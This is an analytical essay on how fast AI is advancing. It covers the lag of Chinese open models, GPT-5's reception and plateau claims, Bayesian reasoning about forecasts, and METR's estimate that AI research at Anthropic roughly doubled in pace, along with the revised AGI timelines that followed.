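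The following spring, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) measured the lag by placing 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, and it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked as good as American models that were only two months old. V4's lag was clearest on tests that no developer could have trained on. It scored 44% at rewriting programs in another language, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the two were within a few points of each other in math contests. CAISI's job includes advancing American leadership in AI, so finding a large lag suits it, but it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which left little room to pick favorable ones.

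Most other estimates compare open models with closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. This is a reasonable substitute because the best open models are now Chinese. Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months on its index, and later found an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Faults at the outside companies that host open models for private testing may explain some of the difference, but a larger lag on private tests fits what CAISI found with V4.

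The same analysis found that the lag was smallest around R1's release and had grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found nearly the opposite: the lag peaked near ten months at V3, then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. This second analysis relies on a single index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the first combines many tests but depends on judgments about which results to include. Both found that a lag remained, but it is unclear whether it has grown or shrunk since R1.

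The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented joint British and American tests of a newer Moonshot model. The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that month that open models were four to seven months behind in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

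Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, has come closest to the top. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, with 58 points to Kimi's 55. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi was 93 days behind the best closed models, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If private tests still show nearly twice the lag of public ones, Kimi's real lag is probably five or six months.

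| Period | Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | From METR's horizons | Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-4 | 18 months |
| December 2024 | METR | V3 with the best models | 6 months |
| January to March 2025 | METR | R1 with the best models | 7 months (about 4 at release) |
| April 2026 | NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models | 8 months |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models with closed ones | 4 months on average |
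| July 2026 | AISI | Open models with closed ones, cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 3 months |

When progress speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months can mean a growing difference in ability. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model six months behind had a little over half the leader's horizon. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026, a model six months behind has less than a third.

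In hindsight, R1's release in January 2025 is best read as a sign that China had become a close follower and that costs were falling roughly as people in the industry expected. Amodei was mostly right about this, but he also predicted that several companies would be able to produce good reasoning models only briefly, because the leaders would soon spend far more on training. Almost two years later, Chinese companies are still releasing competitive reasoning models within months of the leaders.

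## What GPT-5 showed about the pace of progress

GPT-5 was good evidence that AI was still improving at about its recent pace, and it gave people very little reason to change their estimate of when AGI would arrive. Many people concluded that progress had stalled, because they compared the model with what they expected from its name and judged it during its chaotic first week.

### A bad launch for a good model

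OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped raise expectations for GPT-5. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* that Altman had implied the model could amount to AGI. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, replied that Altman had hinted AGI might come fairly soon but had never said GPT-5 would be AGI. Either way, a model that only kept to the trend was bound to disappoint people who had heard the hints.

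OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that sends each question to one of them. The router malfunctioned at launch, so the weaker, fast model answered some hard questions. METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes is for the reasoning model, so METR and disappointed users were partly judging different models.

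Other mistakes made OpenAI look careless. A chart in the launch presentation had a taller bar for a score of 52.8% than for one of 69.1%. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, and many people who were fond of the older model complained that GPT-5 was cold. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the company brought GPT-4o back within days. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

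The faults in GPT-5's launch provide almost no evidence about the pace of AI progress. A broken router, a bad chart and a colder tone are about as likely when progress is fast as when it has stopped, so their Bayes factor is close to 1.

### Most of the gain had already arrived

The same system card lists o3 as the predecessor of GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier, and most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had come by that release. On METR's original estimates, the time horizon doubled 4.8 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 4.2 of those doublings had come by o3. On the ability scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, the share of the gain that had come by o3 was nearly the same, at 87%. GPT-5 therefore added 12% or 13% of the total gain since GPT-4, in the last 13% of the time between the two releases.

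Peter Wildeford (2025) wrote in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that o1 and o3 were the real shocks since GPT-4, because they introduced reasoning models. OpenAI first demonstrated o3 in December 2024, and its results were much better than people had expected. Anyone who revised their forecast then had already accounted for most of what GPT-5 could do. By contrast, OpenAI released only one notable model, GPT-3.5, between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

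GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether making models bigger still improves them. The day after the launch, Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quoted Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model at OpenAI. He said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times more computing than the model before for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and that GPT-5 had not. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put another hundredfold step at about 10^27 operations, which would take an ordinary laptop 30 million years.

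Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Epoch's explanation is that the training that teaches models to reason now improved them much more per dollar than before. In its rough illustration, a company that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. Scaling up the reasoning training further would have required more data and experiments than OpenAI had time for, with competitors close behind.

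Marcus had written that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". When critics pointed out that OpenAI had not scaled it up much, he answered that, if so, there was even more reason to think OpenAI knew scaling had reached diminishing returns. This argument has some merit. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research who expects much faster progress than Marcus does, also took GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining. But OpenAI's choice shows only that pretraining had become a worse investment than the alternative, since a company will switch to a cheaper way of getting the same improvement even if the old way still works.

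GPT-4.5 is better evidence about scale than GPT-5, because OpenAI did make GPT-4.5 much bigger. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. The earlier release was more informative but drew less attention, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. GPT-4.5 was bad news for progress through pretraining alone, though AI kept improving by other means.

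### One score, six expectations

The day after the launch, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer that GPT-5 was "somewhat above-trend". Greenblatt (2025) called it slightly below trend. Both were judging the same result, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The table compares that result with six predictions, using METR's estimates from the time, and gives each difference in doublings.

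| Expectation for GPT-5 | Predicted horizon | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| No progress since o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | +0.6 |
| METR's long-run trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour 41 minutes | +0.4 |
| METR's long-run trend, starting from o3 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 0.0 |
| Greenblatt's own forecast, written before the launch | 2 hours 45 minutes | −0.3 |
| Doubling every 120 days, starting from o3 | 2 hours 57 minutes | −0.4 |
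| A very fast 2025 | 8 hours | −1.8 |

Barnes was right judged by the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured since 2019, especially if the starting point is a model released before o3. Greenblatt was using the faster trend of 2024 and 2025. Because the typical error is half a doubling or more, GPT-5's score can't show which of the middle four expectations was right. It should move a forecast that depends on them by only a few weeks, as in the earlier worked example. The score is clear evidence against the eight-hour prediction and weaker evidence against a stall.

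Other results from that summer were mixed. Transformer noted that GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's existing models on a number of coding tests, and much worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. But in July, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts surveyed in 2022 had given this an 8.6% chance by 2025, according to figures Mowshowitz quoted. An Epoch researcher cautioned that the year's problems had been fairly easy. Even so, a forecaster who counted GPT-5 as evidence of slower progress in August but ignored the math result was choosing evidence by how much publicity it got.

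METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that AI's ability to work without human help might have recently advanced "even faster than the long-term trend".

### Sacks's argument, step by step

In a post on 9 August, David Sacks based his case on the absence of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He cited the models' similar scores, how often they overtook one another, and the different specialties they were developing.

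Under one theory of rapid takeoff, a leader does pull away from its rivals, but only once AI does a large share of AI research. In METR's trial from the first half of 2025, AI tools still slowed experienced programmers down. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of a rapid takeoff, placed the takeoff in 2027. Someone who believed that scenario and someone who thought takeoff impossible would therefore both have expected closely matched models in the summer of 2025.

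To illustrate how much the clustering should count, suppose a person gives a 5% chance to a takeoff that has already begun, 45% to one that begins later, and 50% to none at all. Suppose also that the chance of seeing closely matched models is 10% in the first case, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. After seeing such models, the person should put less than 1% on a takeoff already under way, 44% on a later one and 55% on none. The total chance of a takeoff falls from 50% to 45%. Sacks's evidence nearly rules out a takeoff that has already begun, but few people believed in one.

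The evidence is weaker still if companies keep their best models to themselves. According to Roytburg, Altman said that same month that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Scores for public models can't show how far apart the private ones are. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company with an exceptional model for coding and research might not hurry to release it, because competitors would use it too.

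Clustering is even weaker evidence about whether AGI is near, and companies that keep overtaking one another must all be improving. Two of Sacks's other observations are more relevant. If models are specializing, progress in one skill may not carry over to the rest, and AGI would need separate work on each. And if people must still prompt models heavily, check their output and repeat the process, then AI in August 2025 was well short of AGI. This second point is correct about how good AI was, but a forecast also depends on how fast it was improving.

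| Observation | Against a takeoff by August 2025 | Against a later takeoff | Against AGI soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores | Strong | Weak | None |
| Frequent overtaking | Strong | Weak | None |
| Different specialties | Some | Weak | Some |
| Heavy prompting and checking | Some | None | Some |

The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted the post on Marginal Revolution, drew a narrower conclusion. He was pleased with GPT-5 and thought it counted against the most extreme scenarios, whether utopian or destructive. His conclusion is easier to defend than Sacks's, because a model that performs close to the trend is evidence against forecasts far above it.

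### The best case for changing a forecast

Greenblatt had taken one of those forecasts seriously. At the start of 2025, he put about a 25% chance on AI that could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. In the post he wrote after GPT-5 came out, he cut this to about 15%. That lowers the odds from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, a Bayes factor of 0.53. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell much less, from 50% to 45%, so his median hardly moved.

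He said that at the start of the year there had been decent arguments for expecting a sudden leap. Companies had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning models, and several were preparing much larger training runs. He thought time horizons might have reached eight hours by August if both had gone well. The companies did scale up, and progress was somewhat faster than the historical average, but there was no large jump.

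Losing that one possibility could explain the whole revision. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance to a very fast 2025, after which full automation by 2029 would be 50% likely, and a 70% chance to an ordinary year, after which it would be 14% likely. The overall probability would be about 25%. If the year's evidence cuts the chance of the fast scenario from 30% to 3%, the overall probability falls to about 15%. If the leap had come, the same forecaster should have moved most of the way to 50%, which is consistent with the rule that the expected change in a belief must be zero.

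Greenblatt also worked through what would have to happen by 2029. His first step was an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, between eight and nine doublings short of that. At the 170-day doubling time he expected, those doublings would take about four years. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he thought had about a 25% chance. After that, he expected automating research engineering to take probably more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps three to 18 months more.

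He did not think AI had plateaued. In the same post, he wrote that the year's results made continued fast progress more likely relative to the possibility that AI had started to level off soon after GPT-4. A year of steady progress is evidence against both a plateau and a sharp acceleration.

One reader on Redwood Research's blog asked why this was not overreacting to a single model, suggesting that OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors, or even to avoid alarming the public. Greenblatt replied that most of the revision did not come from GPT-5, which had only prompted him to write it up, and that a more accurate title would have called it an update from 2025 as a whole. His reply is mostly convincing, because the fast scenario was already very unlikely before GPT-5 came out. Grok 4 had scored 109 minutes in July, so reaching eight hours by early August would have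 taken more than two doublings in a month. But in a short post announcing the change, Greenblatt listed GPT-5's slightly below-trend result as one of two reasons, and a shortfall of 0.3 doublings deserved almost no weight.

Another objection was that forecasters relied too much on one data set. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post accepted that METR's was the best available for extrapolation, but warned that it "could easily turn out to not imply what we think it implies". METR's later remeasurement supports this worry. Greenblatt had expected the horizon to grow by about 0.9 doublings from o3 to GPT-5. METR measured 0.6 in August, then 0.8 in January after enlarging its set of tasks, which was close to his prediction.

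By the following spring he had fully reversed the cut. In a 2026 Redwood Research piece on software engineering (SWE), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at perhaps 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations. He wrote that this was not much of an update by itself, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as it could easily test its own work. He now estimated the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months, rather than the 135 days he had estimated in August.

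Greenblatt may have been right to lower the forecast in August despite the later reversal, because new evidence can undo a reasonable change. But he judged that 2025 was not an unusually fast year when more than four months of it remained, and he relied on a score that METR later revised upward. A smaller cut, to perhaps 18% or 20%, would have allowed for the remaining months and for possible error in the score. He described his probabilities as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they change when he thinks about them more.

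### The plateau claim, sixteen months later

When GPT-5 came out, the Meta researcher François Fleuret said, "We are seeing the plateau." If he was right, later models should have stayed close to GPT-5's level.

For a few months this was hard to rule out. In November 2025 METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's next major coding model. That was only a quarter of a doubling above GPT-5 after three and a half months, and at that pace the horizon would take more than a year to double. METR still called the result on-trend, because the confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Anyone following only OpenAI might reasonably have become more worried about a slowdown. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month, with a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval for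 Opus 4.6 was very wide, but even its lower bound of 5.3 hours was well above METR's revised estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.

By November 2026 the predictions differed enough to compare. The table projects that revised figure for GPT-5 forward 470 days, to the date of METR's most recent update.

| Prediction in August 2025 | Expected horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plateau | About 4 hours |
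| METR's long-run trend (212 days) | About 17 hours |
| Greenblatt's expectation (170 days) | About 24 hours |
| Faster trend (120 days) | About 54 hours |
| Reported for the best models | About a working week, or 40 hours |

METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the 40 hours is only roughly comparable with earlier results. But it would have to be too high by a factor of about ten for the plateau to be right, and by a factor of more than two for the slower trend to be right. The fast trend was the closest, although GPT-5 had seemed to count slightly against it.

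In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That period includes the summer of 2025, when people announced a plateau. METR also guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

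Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters still took the speedup seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that a speedup of this size was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario some of them had helped write. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

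If METR is even roughly right, Sacks was wrong to think the August releases had disproved the idea that AI would speed up AI research. AI was apparently doing so a year later, so progress can accelerate while the leading models stay closely matched, at least at first. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best model on the Artificial Analysis index.

Some claims from August 2025 have held up better than the claim that progress had plateaued. Marcus wrote that AGI by 2027 seemed remote, and later said that eight to 15 years was more plausible than four. AGI has not arrived, so this forecast could still prove right, although the evidence since then has mostly gone against it. Whether Sriram Krishnan was right that GPT-5 had "effectively proven wrong" the idea of imminent AGI depends on what "imminent" means. Mowshowitz thought the claim was reasonable for the following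 six months or perhaps a year, but wrong for the longer periods that policy has to cover.

Progress has also been uneven, as disappointed users partly noticed. Greenblatt found in 2026 that AI's judgment, such as knowing which idea to pursue or whether work is good, was improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. In 2025 comments that Mowshowitz discussed, Altman said that chatbots were "not going to get much better", but that the underlying models were still improving rapidly. Someone who used GPT-5 only for casual conversation could have been right that little had changed, but that gave them no grounds for a conclusion about AGI.

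## When one result should change a forecast a great deal

GPT-5's score justified moving a forecast by a few weeks. In November 2026, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led the *AI 2027* forecasters to bring their dates forward by about a year or more. Such a large change can be rational if the forecaster had thought the result very unlikely, the measurement was good, and the result bears on the step that the forecast depends on.

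### What a large change requires

An improbable result is a reason to abandon a view only if some other view made it more probable. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model of AI progress that gives a 4% chance of a large speedup in AI research by November 2026. The forecaster gives the other 10% to a rival view, in which AI contributes more to research and the chance of a large speedup is 40%. If the forecaster knows for certain that the speedup happened, the Bayes factor is 10, and the probability of the rival view rises from 10% to 53%.

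But forecasters usually see only a report of the result, and the report can be wrong. Suppose an evaluator reports a large speedup 80% of the time when there is one, and occasionally when there isn't.

| Chance of a false alarm | Bayes factor | Probability of the rival view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 53% |
| 5% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 18% |

A more surprising result needs a more reliable measurement. If the false-alarm rate is even 5%, someone who believes the original model should think the report is more likely to be a false alarm than a real speedup, because the model gave a real speedup only a 4% chance.

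The effect on an AGI forecast also depends on how likely the remaining steps are, so forecasters who agree about the evidence can be right to change their forecasts by very different amounts. Suppose AGI by 2029 requires AI to take over AI research and then to master all other expert work, and new evidence raises the chance of the first step from 20% to 60%. A forecaster who thinks the second step would then have a 25% chance of happening by 2029 should raise the chance of AGI from 5% to 15%. One who thinks the second step would have a 90% chance should raise the chance of AGI from 18% to 54%.

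Forecasters who name the decisive evidence in advance will find it harder to dismiss if it later appears. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from a new model, Mythos Preview. Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he defined a true fourfold gain as being worth as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed. He thought this very unlikely, but said it would radically shorten his timelines.

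### A trend break or an outlier

A surprisingly good model might be a lucky result, a one-time gain, or the start of a trend break, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every seven months, and a new model's time horizon is twice as long as the trend implied.

| Explanation | Distance above the old trend seven months later | 14 months later |
|---|---|---|
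| Lucky score | None | None |
| One-time gain, such as an unusually large model | One doubling | One doubling |
| Trend break, with horizons now doubling every 3.5 months | Two doublings | Three doublings |

The first surprising model could be explained by luck, a one-time gain or a trend break. If a model seven months later lands two doublings above the old trend, and the total error is 0.7 doublings, the result favors a trend break over luck by about 59 to 1, but over a one-time gain by only 2.8 to 1. Forecasters can therefore rule out luck long before they can rule out a one-time gain.

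People had this problem with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might be temporary, because leaks described the model as larger than Anthropic's Opus models and the company may have used an unusual amount of computing power. If so, progress would slow again once computing power returned to trend. Mowshowitz accepted that the public models' scores alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but argued that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models could not. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

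A standard test for a change in trend fits one straight line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after a chosen date, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the errors by more than chance would. The test is too easy to pass if the forecaster chose the date because the data seemed to bend there. A safer method is to base the date on something outside the series, such as the introduction of a new training method, and then check whether later results follow the new line.

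Combining several companies' revenue can also create a break in the trend that none of them experienced. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the total revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic had become a larger part of it. Todd thought the acceleration would be real if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year after it accounted for most of the revenue.

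### The cost of waiting

More data would answer many of these questions, but perhaps too late to be useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR, the forecaster whom Claude Opus 4.6 had surprised, had given time horizons only a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after a single very noisy score, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was too low. The best models had reached roughly 40 hours by November, so waiting for that confirmation would have meant planning around the low forecast for eight more months.

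Waiting may not bring cleaner data. Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of METR's November update that AI's abilities were getting harder to measure.

A forecaster can partly revise a forecast immediately and leave expensive decisions for later. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of harm if AI advanced very rapidly. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an advance is above 5%. If the preparations cost $10 billion, the chance has to be above 50%. A government whose revised estimate is 25% should therefore make the $1 billion preparations now. It can wait for more evidence before deciding on the $10 billion ones, provided it would still have time to act.

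### Two revisions by the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months and publishes its reasons. It often forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
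|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four main reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its tasks, and three new models had scores. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

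These reasons overlap, since the new tasks and models led the authors to shorten the doubling time. Kokotajlo's lower requirement is a different kind of change, because it is a judgment about what automation takes. It removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace. That judgment may therefore account for roughly a third of the shift in his median, or less if later doublings get faster.

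In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. That understates the change for Kokotajlo, whose median date had moved earlier by more than half a year and was now 15 months away.

The August update also added a method that does not rely on METR's time horizons. It starts with how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at twofold, a gain of 1. He thought an Automated Coder would mean a speedup of about 20-fold, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, which at five months each would take 21 months, until May 2028. The group became somewhat more confident because its three methods gave similar dates.

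### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

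The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the old rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

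When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the later growth is not real.

METR's overall estimate of about twofold (range 1.3 to 3) applies to well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It credited AI with 80% of the current speedup, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025.

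The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation, that Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. A comment on METR's study in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, noted that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speedup on top of the 2024 one, the best models overall might now be improving at four times the original pace, but they are not. This explanation fits the lower estimate for all developers. A delayed gain would leave Anthropic's pace at about double, whereas a growing contribution from AI should push it higher.

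Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from properly comparing these explanations. The company told METR it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

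Anthropic had some reason to welcome the finding. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress supports both the sale and the call for a slowdown. In public, though, the company had been giving a lower figure. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main study, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July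 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a twofold speedup to a 2027 forecast

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

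They then applied Bayes' rule by filtering. Their model simulates many possible futures under different assumptions, and they kept only the ones in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI that a company would choose over the best team of human researchers working without AI, arrived by February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May. Simpler extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, and one to mid-2028.

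The authors' forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AGI, which they define as AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

The 1.7-fold figure was extremely surprising to their model, but METR's range also allows much less surprising ones.

| Overall speedup | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
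|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the true overall figure is near the low end of METR's range, the study hardly contradicts his forecast. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, so someone who believed that estimate would also have been less surprised.

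Another weakness of filtering is that it discards nearly all the simulations and relies on the few in which AI was already unusually powerful. The authors were still investigating why their model had missed the speedup, and if its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may be a poor guide to what happens next. They said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

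### The case that people updated too quickly

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were updating too quickly and, separately, that they updated more readily in one direction.

The study concerns AI research, not all expert work. An AI might automate research at Anthropic and still lack the data or experience to do other jobs, and METR did not test whether one ability leads to the other. This gives long-timeline forecasters a reason to revise their dates for automated AI research much more than their dates for AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, instead expects that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build AI that could do those other jobs.

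Naam's evidence of a widening gap between benchmarks and real work inside OpenAI gives the doubters some support. It suggests that even in AI research, there may be tasks at which AI is improving more slowly than Anthropic's index is rising.

Tadepalli's second objection is about experimental compute, the computing that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but did not rule out experimental compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. In Greenblatt's model of research, software progress is proportional to

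labor^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling experimental compute relative to its trend therefore makes software progress about 37% faster. Software is only part of overall progress, so Tadepalli put the overall speedup at 1.24-fold. That is almost a third of a doubling on a log scale, even if AI helps no more than before.

In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that if Anthropic had increased experimental compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity, AI's share of the speedup would fall below 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. When labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the growth in software progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

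The third objection is that researchers overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report a 12-fold speedup. Tadepalli tested a smaller, sevenfold speedup by asking what a company should give up to get it. In Greenblatt's model, the company should accept losing 91% of its experimental compute. Or it should accept losing 98% of its researchers, because adding people helps much less than making the existing ones faster. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

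OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3-fold. But this figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's. Tadepalli thought the true speedup was a little higher.

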